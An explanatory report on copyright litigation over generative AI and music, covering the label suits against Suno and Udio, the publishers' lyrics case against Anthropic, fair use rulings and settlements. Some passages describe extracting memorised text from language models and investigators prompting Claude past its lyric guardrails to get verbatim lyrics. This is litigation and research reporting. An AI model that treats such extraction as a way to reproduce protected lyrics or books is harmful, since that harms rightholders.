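# Music industry copyright suits against Suno, Udio, Anthropic and OpenAI

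## What the law protects in a song and how an AI model can copy it

Since 2023 the music industry has brought copyright suits against companies that build generative AI. The major record labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) sued Suno and Udio, which turn short written descriptions into finished songs. Music publishers, beginning with Concord, ABKCO and Universal's publishing arm, sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, over song lyrics. In Germany the collecting society GEMA, which licenses works and collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued Suno and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and won against both in Munich. The complaints concern unlicensed training on songs, outputs that reproduce them, or both.

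### Two copyrights in one song

A song on a streaming service has two copyrights. One protects the musical composition, meaning the melody, harmony and lyrics, and is usually controlled by a music publisher. The other protects the sound recording, a particular recorded performance, and usually belongs to a record label. Leonard Cohen, John Cale and Jeff Buckley all recorded the same composition, Cohen's "Hallelujah", and each recording has its own copyright.

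This division largely explains who sues whom. A chatbot that answers in text can reproduce lyrics but not a recorded performance, so the claim belongs to the publishers. The lawyer Barry Sookman describes the plaintiffs in the first suit against Anthropic as eight publishing companies with rights in millions of compositions. A music generator has to learn from audio, and the labels control most commercially released audio.

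Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the recording copyright covers only the recorded sounds themselves, so a soundalike made from scratch does not infringe it, however close the imitation. Labels therefore have a reason to sue over copying during training, since an output that merely resembles a recording may be lawful. The composition copyright covers the tune and lyrics, so a new performance can still infringe it. This is why GEMA, whose members write and publish compositions, can sue the makers of both chatbots and music generators.

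### Where copying can happen

An AI company can copy a song when it collects training data, when it trains the model, and when the model answers a user. A court may rule differently on each of these stages.

A company first collects files, and how it obtained them can matter as much as what it did with them. The labels' allegations include stream ripping, or saving a permanent copy of audio that a service offers only for streaming. Some publishers allege that Anthropic took lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries.

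Training then creates more copies. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup's ruling in a suit by three book authors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the process in detail. Anthropic made a working copy of each selected book, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then a copy in which numbers stood for short sequences of characters. It duplicated that last version so many times during training that it called even estimating the number impractical. The authors contended that the finished model also held a compressed copy of each book, and Alsup assumed this was true without deciding it.

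Whether a finished model can itself be a "copy" in the legal sense remains contested. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts can order infringing material destroyed, as they have with bootleg DVDs, and could in principle do the same with a model. If a model is a copy, a company that publishes it for download would also be distributing that copy.

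The most familiar kind of copying happens in a model's output, when a user asks for a song and receives its words. Companies try to prevent this with guardrails, which are filters and training meant to stop a model from giving out protected text or audio. A guardrail can block the answer without removing whatever the model retained. In a March 2026 motion, the publishers in the first Anthropic suit asked for separate findings that training and outputs each infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

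### How a model memorises

A model has memorised training material when its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, retain the material well enough that someone can extract it nearly intact. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability that it reproduces a whole line word for word is the product of the probabilities of the line's tokens.

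If a model gives each correct token in a ten-token lyric line a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole line about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, it will produce the line about once in ten billion attempts (0.1¹⁰). A probability of 0.1 is still far better than chance, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. A model could do that well at every step from general patterns in English and songwriting, and still almost never produce the whole line.

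Differences in per-token probability matter more in longer passages. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce a 50-token passage exactly about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so only about 0.5% of the time. A long verbatim passage is therefore strong evidence that the model retained the text, because chance is not a plausible explanation.

Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to 14 models whose parameters are public, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half the books at random and half by hand. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each position they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of 0.1% or higher as extraction.

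The results varied widely from book to book. Passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing verbatim covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. Given only the book's first few words, the model could be made to generate nearly all of it. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta at the time, coverage at the 50% level was 0.12%. Across Books3 as a whole, the model had memorised perhaps 0.6% of passages, but that average includes some books it had memorised in full.

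To check whether the method was counting chance matches as memorization, the team tested Llama on books from 2025, which came out after its training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. The team also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. On one such book, it could complete only widely repeated quotations, including verses from the King James Bible.

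*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research linking memorisation to larger models and to text that recurs in the training data. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and choruses repeat within a song, so hit songs are probably more like *Harry Potter* than *Sandman Slim* in this respect. However, the book study did not test lyrics, audio or chatbots with guardrails. It is better evidence of what a model contains than of how often an ordinary user would see it.

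The findings suit neither side entirely. They undercut the companies' claim that models hold only abstract statistics. They also undercut the claim that a model stores everything it trained on, and they push plaintiffs towards proving memorisation song by song. (Lemley appears among Meta's lawyers in the record of Kadrey's suit, which makes the findings about Llama harder to dismiss as partisan.)

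### Fair use and the two California rulings

In the United States, the companies' main defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

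The defendant must prove fair use. Much of the argument under the first factor is about whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that AI companies say training qualifies and that they cannot build competitive models without copyrighted material. Songs are creative works and training normally copies them whole, so on a simple reading the second and third factors seem to weigh against the developer. Two rulings about books, issued by the same California court two days apart in June 2025, complicate that reading, and the parties in the music cases now argue over both.

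In *Bartz*, Alsup granted Anthropic summary judgment on training. Summary judgment is a decision made without a trial when the material facts are not in dispute. Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads widely and then writes something new. IPWatchdog (2025) reported that the second fair use factor went against Anthropic because the books were expressive, while the third favoured it because training needed whole works. Alsup reasoned that even if the model had memorised the books, any copies that training reasonably required served the same transformative purpose.

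Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that building this library was a separate use and was not fair use. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, but expressly left that question undecided. Anthropic had also bought millions of print books and scanned them, which Alsup found to be fair use. The company settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, according to *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026).

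*Bartz* is of limited help to Anthropic in the lyrics litigation because the music publishers allege that Claude gave users infringing outputs. The authors in *Bartz* never alleged this about their books. Alsup stressed that more than once, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it "a different case".

Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, also ruled for the AI company and found the training highly transformative. The second factor again favoured the authors, and the third favoured Meta. But Chhabria considered the fourth factor the most important and thought Alsup had brushed it aside. Alsup had likened competition from AI-written books to competition from schoolchildren who are taught to write. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

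Under the theory of market dilution, a flood of AI-made works can harm the market for human works even when no output copies any of them. Chhabria expected the harm to vary. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known ones might not, and ordinary romance and spy novels seemed vulnerable. The opinion lists songs among the things that generative AI could produce without end.

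Meta won because the thirteen authors focused on two other arguments, both of which failed, and offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but Chhabria found the snippets too small to matter. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing books as training data. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since any plaintiff could claim a lost market if the market consists of licences for the very use in dispute. His discussion of dilution did not decide the case and binds no other judge, but later plaintiffs can use it as a guide to the evidence they should bring.

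Music plaintiffs may be well placed to make this argument, because a music generator trained on songs produces songs that compete for the same listeners. The argument is harder to make against a general chatbot such as Claude, since most of what Claude writes is not lyrics. Chhabria also noted that a company that loses on fair use does not always have to stop what it is doing, and will often have to pay for a licence instead.

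The law firm Fenwick identifies a second split between the judges, over pirated sources. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the transformative training they were for. Which approach a court follows could matter a good deal to a label that alleges stream ripping.

### What the appeals courts have decided

No appeals court has resolved the disagreement. *Bartz* ended with the settlement. In June 2026 the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked for permission to appeal early, but only on Meta's downloading from pirate libraries. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026) reports that they did not seek review of the dilution ruling. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that on July 8 Chhabria made them wait because he preferred to send the issue to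 the appeals court with other cases in a "tidy package".

The first US appellate ruling on fair use in AI training came in a dispute over legal research. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had trained a search engine on thousands of headnotes from its rival Westlaw. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called it "an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner.

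Rightholders in music can point to that reasoning, particularly against a service whose songs compete with the songs it learned from. The companies can reply that ROSS's system wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, a difference the court noted. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Judges in California, New York and Massachusetts may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

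### The European exception and the price of losing

The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rightholder has opted out. The copier may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires.

In the United States, a copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss. The maximum is ordinarily $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Because these damages are awarded per work, the possible award grows with the number of songs in the complaint, not the number of times each song was copied during training.

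The amount at stake therefore depends largely on how many songs a suit covers. The publishers' first suit against Anthropic covers about 500 songs, for a theoretical maximum of around $75 million. Hong reports that their second suit covers more than 20,000 works and seeks over $3 billion. At $150,000 each, 20,000 works come to $3 billion.

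## The record labels against Suno and Udio: the suits and the licensing settlements

On June 24, 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Udio in federal court in New York. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), managed both cases. The labels sought declarations of infringement, court orders to stop the infringement, and damages, according to RIAA's *Record Companies Bring Landmark Cases for Responsible AI Against Suno and Udio* (2024). Both suits concern sound recordings. The Suno complaint covered 560 of them, which the labels called a sample because Suno would not tell them what it had trained on.

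By early December 2026, Warner had settled with both companies, Universal had settled only with Udio, and Sony had settled with neither.

| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled October 2025 |
| Warner | Settled November 2025 | Settled November 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

### How the labels tried to prove copying

Before the suit, Suno told the labels that its training data was "confidential business information", so they looked for evidence in the generator's output. Universal, Sony and Warner's *Complaint* (2024) against Suno describes how the labels wrote prompts giving a well-known recording's decade, genre and style of singing. They also supplied the original lyrics, which made similarities in melody and rhythm easier to hear.

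For Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", one prompt specified 1950s rock and roll, twelve-bar blues and an energetic male singer-guitarist. The labels collected 29 outputs that resembled the song. One had the chorus's distinctive rhythm and the same melodic shape on the words "go Johnny, go, go". Another opened with two lines whose melody was nearly identical to Berry's, with two small rhythmic changes and a switch between major and minor.

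Some of the resemblance is unsurprising, since lyrics partly determine a song's rhythm. But they don't determine its pitches, so the matching melodies are good evidence that Suno's model had learned the song. The melodies are weaker evidence that it learned from Berry's own recording, since a cover version has the same tune. The labels said their test only sometimes reveals what a model trained on.

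Producer tags, the short sounds that producers put in recordings as signatures, are stronger evidence of what a model was trained on. One Suno output began with CashMoneyAP's tag, although the prompt had not mentioned him. A model would be unlikely to generate that sound without training on recordings that contained it.

The labels offered these outputs as evidence of copying during training and did not claim that the outputs infringed. They reserved the right to make that claim if they later found that outputs contained parts of the original recordings. This caution makes sense because copyright in a recording does not cover new recordings that imitate it. Because the labels' claims concern copying during training, the case depends heavily on whether that copying was fair use.

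### What Suno and Udio answered

In its answer of August 2024, Suno admitted that building its service had involved "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. Suno thereby conceded much of what the labels had set out to prove, but it did not admit infringement. It argued that the copying was fair use, and Udio has relied on the same defence.

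Both companies also raised the defence of copyright misuse, which applies when owners use their copyrights to restrain competition. Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al* summarises the argument as an attack on the labels' "monopolistic hold" on the industry.

Suno bases its fair use defense on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two California rulings that found training on books transformative. It describes its copying as a back-end process, invisible to the public, that led to a new product. The labels reply that Suno copied music to make competing music that people listen to for the same reasons. The outputs match the originals more closely here than in *Bartz*, where infringing outputs were not at issue. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS also helps the labels on this point.

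### The stream-ripping claim

In May 2025 Suno told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. That September, weeks after Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, the labels asked to add a claim about how Suno had obtained its recordings.

According to the labels, the downloading worked like this:

1. YouTube stores a recording as a media file but conceals the file's address with an encryption measure that the labels call a "rolling cipher".
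2. YouTube's player works out the address and streams the audio to the listener.
3. YT-DLP gets around the cipher, finds the file and saves a permanent copy.
4. Suno put the saved copies into its training data.

Section 1201(a) of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. It does not ban circumventing a measure that only prevents copying. Suno argues that anyone can play YouTube videos for free, so YouTube's cipher controls copying rather than access. The labels say the cipher conceals the media file, which is what Suno downloaded.

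The Section 1201 claim could succeed even if training is fair use, because fair use excuses copying, while Section 1201 concerns how someone got access to the work. A court could decide that Suno was free to train on a recording but broke the law when it obtained the file. The labels would then not need the court to side with Alsup over Chhabria on whether pirated sources count separately in the fair use analysis. Suno could still argue that its fair use defence matters to this claim, since federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether circumvention must be connected to infringement.

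Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who is hearing the Udio case, let Sony's version of the circumvention claim proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). On August 18 Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed the labels to add the claim to the Suno case. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* quotes Saylor's finding that they had stated "a plausible claim". But Saylor wrote that it was not yet clear how the tools worked, and that they might reach the audio by authorised means. Neither judge has ruled that the cipher is an access control or that either company circumvented one.

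In October 2026 Suno again admitted using YT-DLP to obtain training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno denied that this was unlawful and argued that the labels had no standing to bring the section 1201 claim. Its use of the tool is therefore no longer much in dispute. The remaining dispute is mostly over a technical question about the cipher and a legal question about the word "access".

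The labels are asking for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. At one act per recording, that would be $1.4 million for 560 recordings, far below the $84 million maximum for infringing them. The claim is therefore more useful to the labels as a second way to establish liability than as a source of damages.

### The settlements and the licensed services

Universal and Udio announced the first settlement on October 29, 2025. It included a payment to Universal, licences for recordings and compositions, and plans for a subscription service in 2026. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they had made, then reopened downloads for 48 hours after users complained. Universal described the planned service as "licensed and protected", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

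Warner settled with Udio on November 19 and licensed Udio's planned service. Six days later it announced a settlement and partnership with Suno. Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* records that the partnership ended Warner's part in the lawsuit. Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. Free users would be able to play and share songs but not download them, and paying users would have a monthly download limit.

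Download limits matter to the labels because a song that users can't take off Suno or Udio can't compete with the labels' recordings on Spotify. This may partly explain why Universal settled with Udio but not with Suno. Udio agreed to keep users' songs on its own service, while Suno still lets paying customers download theirs.

Suno released v6, the first models from its partnership with Warner, in September 2026. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained them "from the ground up" on licensed data from partners and on user data (Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*). Suno has since named the music companies BMG and Believe as licensors too.

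Suno plans to let users work directly with licensed songs, and says it will include only artists who opt in. But neither Suno nor Warner has disclosed whether artists could keep their recordings out of the training data, or how many songs Warner supplied. According to Brody, Suno did not choose those songs. None of the companies has published the amounts paid in the three settlements.

The deals also bear on fair use. In 2024 the labels argued that unlicensed training threatened a future market for licensing recordings to AI companies. That market now exists, and Suno buys licenses in it. But Chhabria rejected a similar argument in *Kadrey* as circular, and a company's willingness to pay for a license does not prove that the law requires one.

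The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal in June 2026. It alleged that the labels had licensed its members' work for AI training without the musicians' consent and had not shared the settlement money with them, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The union had publicly supported the suits against Suno and Udio two years earlier, when its president, Tino Gagliardi, said that musicians should have consent, credit and fair compensation. Owning a recording does not necessarily entitle a label to keep everything it earns from it, so the case will probably depend on the union's contracts with the labels.

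### From 560 recordings to 60,202

The labels gained access to Suno's training data during the case and searched it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings from their audio. In May 2026 they asked to add 61,026 recordings to the original 560 and said that these were only a small fraction of the matches. Suno objected that the labels had waited until the end of fact-finding to enlarge the case. The labels blamed the delay on Suno, saying it had withheld the data.

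Sony had already lost a similar argument in New York. On June 29 Hellerstein refused to let it add 30,442 recordings to the Udio case, which by then covered 333. He acknowledged Sony's right to sue over all its works but wrote that "there is no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit."

Sony responded in July with a second suit, alleging that Udio had copied an "enormous number" of its recordings for training (Sony Music Entertainment, 2026). Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* puts the number in the thousands.

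Saylor ruled the same way as Hellerstein on August 18, in a separate order from the one on stream ripping. He wrote that Suno was entitled to a timely decision on fair use, which would "likely resolve the predominant issue in this case", and that the labels could sue separately over the other recordings. They did so on September 18, and that case also went to Saylor. The new suit covers 60,202 recordings and repeats the stream-ripping claim, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

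At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for 60,202 recordings would be about $9 billion. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026. The $84 million maximum in the first case is less than 2% of that valuation, so Suno could probably survive losing it, but it could not pay anything close to $9 billion. Although a court could award much less, particularly if it found that the infringement was not wilful, the second suit gives the labels far more bargaining power.

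Sony Music and UMG also allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 model on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Suno denies this and says it used licensed content, users' creations and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026).

Users' songs could be one such route. If people made them with Suno's older models, v6 may have learned indirectly from the recordings used to train those models. It is unclear whether this infringes, because recordings have little protection against soundalikes. The answer matters for Suno's future as well as for damages, since the company could stay in business with a model that did not infringe, even if it lost over the earlier ones.

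### When a fair use ruling might come

On October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he decides fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno argues that a decision in the first case could resolve the main disputes in both: its fair use defence, the theory of market dilution, and the status of the rolling cipher under section 1201(a). Saylor had suggested in August that he might pause a parallel suit. A pause would leave the $9 billion claim in place but delay the work of proving ownership and infringement for each recording.

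A fair use ruling in the summer of 2026 was never likely, though some press coverage in mid-2026 expected one. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) gave August 14, 2026 as the deadline for dispositive motions, which can end a case without a trial. After that, the judge would still have needed replies, probably a hearing, and time to write an opinion.

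The deadline later moved to April 9, 2027. On October 30 Saylor moved it again, to June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' summary of the order. Unless the parties file early, a fair use ruling in the Suno case is unlikely before the second half of 2027. A ruling could come sooner in the Udio case, where document production was due to end in August 2026 and both sides are likely to seek summary judgment.

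### Claims by artists and publishers

Independent artists led by the country singer Tony Justice are also suing Suno for copyright infringement in a proposed class action. Unlike the labels' case, theirs also targets Suno's outputs. Suno argued that the artists had to identify specific infringing songs. In August 2026 Saylor let their federal copyright and DMCA claims continue but dismissed a claim under Tennessee consumer law, according to MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026).

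The musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery lead another proposed class action, which concerns artists' identities instead of copyright. It relies on state laws that protect a person's name, likeness and voice, and on an Illinois biometric data law. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that an amended complaint in November brought the number of named plaintiffs to 20, including The Chicks. They allege that Suno's v6 still accepts artists' names as prompts. Suno says that its current models turn a name into a general description of musical characteristics. Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's earlier motion to dismiss because the amended complaint had replaced the one that the motion challenged, so the denial is little evidence of the claims' strength.

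Publishers have also sued. Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that owners of music rights to songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem sued Suno in November 2026. Publishers may find it easier than labels to challenge Suno's outputs, because the copyright in a composition covers new performances. GEMA has already won against Suno in Munich.

### Are AI songs displacing human ones?

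The labels argue that AI songs will harm their market by competing with human recordings for listeners and royalties, and by giving customers who would have licensed a recording a cheap substitute. In their second suit against Suno, they cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026.

Deezer reported in its October 2026 announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone had artificially inflated the play counts. If that rate still applied, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

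These numbers support the labels' claim that AI can produce songs in huge numbers, but they don't show that many listeners have switched to AI music. Streaming services usually pay rightholders from a shared pool, roughly in proportion to streams, so an unplayed upload takes almost no money from other rightholders. Fraudulent plays can take money from human artists if a service fails to catch them, but that is a different harm from losing listeners.

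The low share does not prove that the harm is small. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so they might attract more listeners on a service that does neither. Its figures also leave out songs played on Suno itself and background music that advertisers or video makers generate instead of licensing a recording. The labels' claim about lost licences may therefore be easier to prove than their claim about lost listeners, but they would need evidence from those advertisers and video makers. However, Deezer counts AI tracks from every generator, and only some come from Suno or Udio.

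The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they lacked evidence of market dilution, and the labels would probably have a similar problem if they relied only on upload counts. To show dilution, the labels need evidence that AI songs have reduced what human recordings earn, or are likely to.

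## The music publishers against Anthropic over song lyrics

In October 2023 Concord, ABKCO and Universal's publishing arm sued Anthropic in Tennessee over the lyrics to about 500 songs. The list now has 499. In 2024 the case moved to California, where Judge Eumi Lee is hearing it. It is much further along than the labels' case against Suno. Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment, and she heard their arguments in October 2026.

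The publishers originally made four claims against Anthropic. The first was that it infringed their copyrights by copying lyrics to train Claude and by reproducing them in Claude's answers. The second and third, contributory and vicarious infringement, would have made Anthropic responsible for infringement by Claude's users, either because it knowingly helped them infringe or because it profited from infringement it could have stopped. The fourth was that Anthropic violated the DMCA by removing copyright management information, such as songwriters' names and copyright notices.

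### The guardrails agreement and the refused injunction

In November 2023 the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have restrained Anthropic while the case went on. The two sides settled part of that request by agreeing that Anthropic would maintain guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics. The court approved the agreement in January 2025 without deciding whether Claude's earlier outputs had infringed.

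That left only training in dispute (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee denies Concord Music's motion for preliminary injunction*, 2025). On March 25, 2025, Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics. She found the request too broad and was not persuaded that the publishers faced "irreparable harm" (Claims Journal, 2025). Money could compensate them if they won. Her ruling left the question of fair use open.

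### The claims over users' infringement

In March 2025, Lee also dismissed the two claims about users and the claim about copyright management information, but let the publishers try again. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports that, in the contributory claim, the publishers had not properly described an infringement by anyone other than Anthropic or shown that Anthropic knew of a specific infringement.

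In their revised complaint, the publishers argued that Anthropic must have known users were asking for lyrics, because it had built lyric filters before the suit began. In October 2025 Lee found the new allegations plausible and let all three claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She also found it plausible that the lyrics drew customers to Claude, which would meet the profit requirement for vicarious infringement. She ruled only on the allegations, before any evidence was tested. The ruling is still awkward for AI companies, because a company that filters its outputs may be creating evidence that it knew what was in them.

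The Supreme Court then made such claims harder to win by narrowing liability for other people's infringement. It ruled unanimously for Cox Communications, an internet provider that record companies had sued over its subscribers' piracy. In April 2026 the publishers moved to drop both claims about users.

Accounts differ on whether the publishers gave up the claims for good. The *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that they sought to dismiss both claims in the first case "with prejudice", which would stop them from bringing the claims again. AI Musicpreneur reports that only a vicarious claim was dismissed, without prejudice, and that a claim against Anthropic's co-founders remains. Only the publishers' second case names the co-founders, so the two accounts probably describe different cases.

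### What Claude produced and who is responsible for it

Without those claims, the publishers have to show that Anthropic itself is liable for what Claude writes. Their main evidence comes from their own prompting. According to Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude gave verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs when the publishers' investigators asked for them, and it also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts. Robert Leonard, the publishers' linguistics expert, compared the outputs with the lyrics and found that they overlapped almost word for word.

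The outputs are strong evidence that Claude had memorised these songs, because chance can't plausibly explain long verbatim passages. Leonard's analysis probably adds little, since anyone can see whether two sets of lyrics match. But the tests don't show how often customers asked for lyrics. Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The publishers cite decisions in which courts treated copies supplied to an investigator as infringing. Such copies may be enough for liability, but the publishers would want evidence about ordinary users to prove harm to the market.

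Anthropic also argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). US law requires a direct infringer to have acted with "volition", which roughly means causing the copying rather than just supplying a system that someone else used to copy. The publishers reply that Anthropic selected the training data and controls the output, and they again cite the guardrails, now as proof of that control. They add that some users received lyrics they hadn't requested.

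This reply is more convincing for the indirect prompts than for a user who typed a song's title and asked for the words. A good deal depends on it. If Lee decides that users do the copying, Anthropic may escape liability for Claude's outputs altogether, because the publishers have given up the claims that would have made it answer for its users. (A Munich court faced a similar question about ChatGPT in GEMA's case against OpenAI.)

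### The fair use arguments, factor by factor

Anthropic admits it trained Claude on the lyrics, along with billions of other copyrighted works, and says this was fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists briefs supporting the publishers from trade bodies for record labels and book publishers. Technology trade groups, copyright professors and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, have filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

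**Purpose of the use.** Anthropic wants Lee to judge training separately from outputs. It says it trained Claude to learn how language works, a purpose the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* found transformative. It also says it never sought out lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), Anthropic describes the lyrics as a by-product of collecting nearly all the public text on the internet, and as a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered.

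The publishers treat training and outputs as parts of one use. They say Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that it could supply lyrics, and that the company's internal records prove it. The public version of their motion redacts much of that evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong it is. If the records show that Anthropic wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics, they would badly damage the argument that lyrics in Claude's outputs are a by-product of training.

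Both sides rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that directs courts to examine the particular use in dispute. The publishers conclude that Claude's usefulness for coding or drug research is irrelevant because nothing shows that it learned to do either from song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers also argue that *Warhol* requires a justification for copying, which Anthropic can't have if it had no particular need for lyrics. The by-product argument therefore makes copying these songs harder for Anthropic to justify, even though it suggests that the company didn't set out to copy them.

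**Nature of the works and amount copied.** The nature of the works probably favours the publishers, as it favoured the authors in both book cases. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lee, has said that lyrics "fall within the core of copyright protection". The publishers say that Anthropic used all or nearly all of each song. Alsup and Chhabria excused the copying of whole books because training required it. That reasoning is harder to apply to an answer that contains the full lyrics.

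**Effect on the market.** The publishers say that Claude competes with the lyrics they already license to LyricFind, Musixmatch, Genius and streaming services, some of which supply other sites and search engines. They argue that someone who gets the words from Claude has no reason to visit a licensed source. Anthropic cites its own experts, who found no sign that Claude had made people less interested in looking up lyrics online and called the present guardrails "extremely effective".

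That evidence reflects Claude with guardrails more than Claude without them. The publishers argue that the legal test is what would happen if the challenged conduct became widespread, and a chatbot that gave anyone any lyrics would be a more serious competitor. The current guardrails also don't show what the earlier ones let through.

The publishers' argument about market dilution concerns new lyrics that Claude writes. An advertiser could ask Claude for a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. AI songs also take a share of streaming royalties. The publishers say that songs written with Claude and similar tools are flooding streaming services and have reached the Billboard charts, according to Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution, say music publishers*.

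Anthropic replies that no one set of Claude's lyrics replaces any particular song, according to Complete Music Update (2026). This doesn't really address Chhabria's theory, which is about the combined effect of many new works. A stronger point for Anthropic is that Universal told investors in March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The statement was about revenue so far, and courts weighing fair use also consider likely future harm. But it is hard to reconcile with the publishers' claim that the harm is "not hypothetical".

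The publishers also have to connect the harm to Claude, which generates text but not audio. A person or another company's model may have written the lyrics of an AI song on Spotify. Evidence that advertisers or songwriters had replaced paid lyricists with Claude would be more useful than a count of AI tracks.

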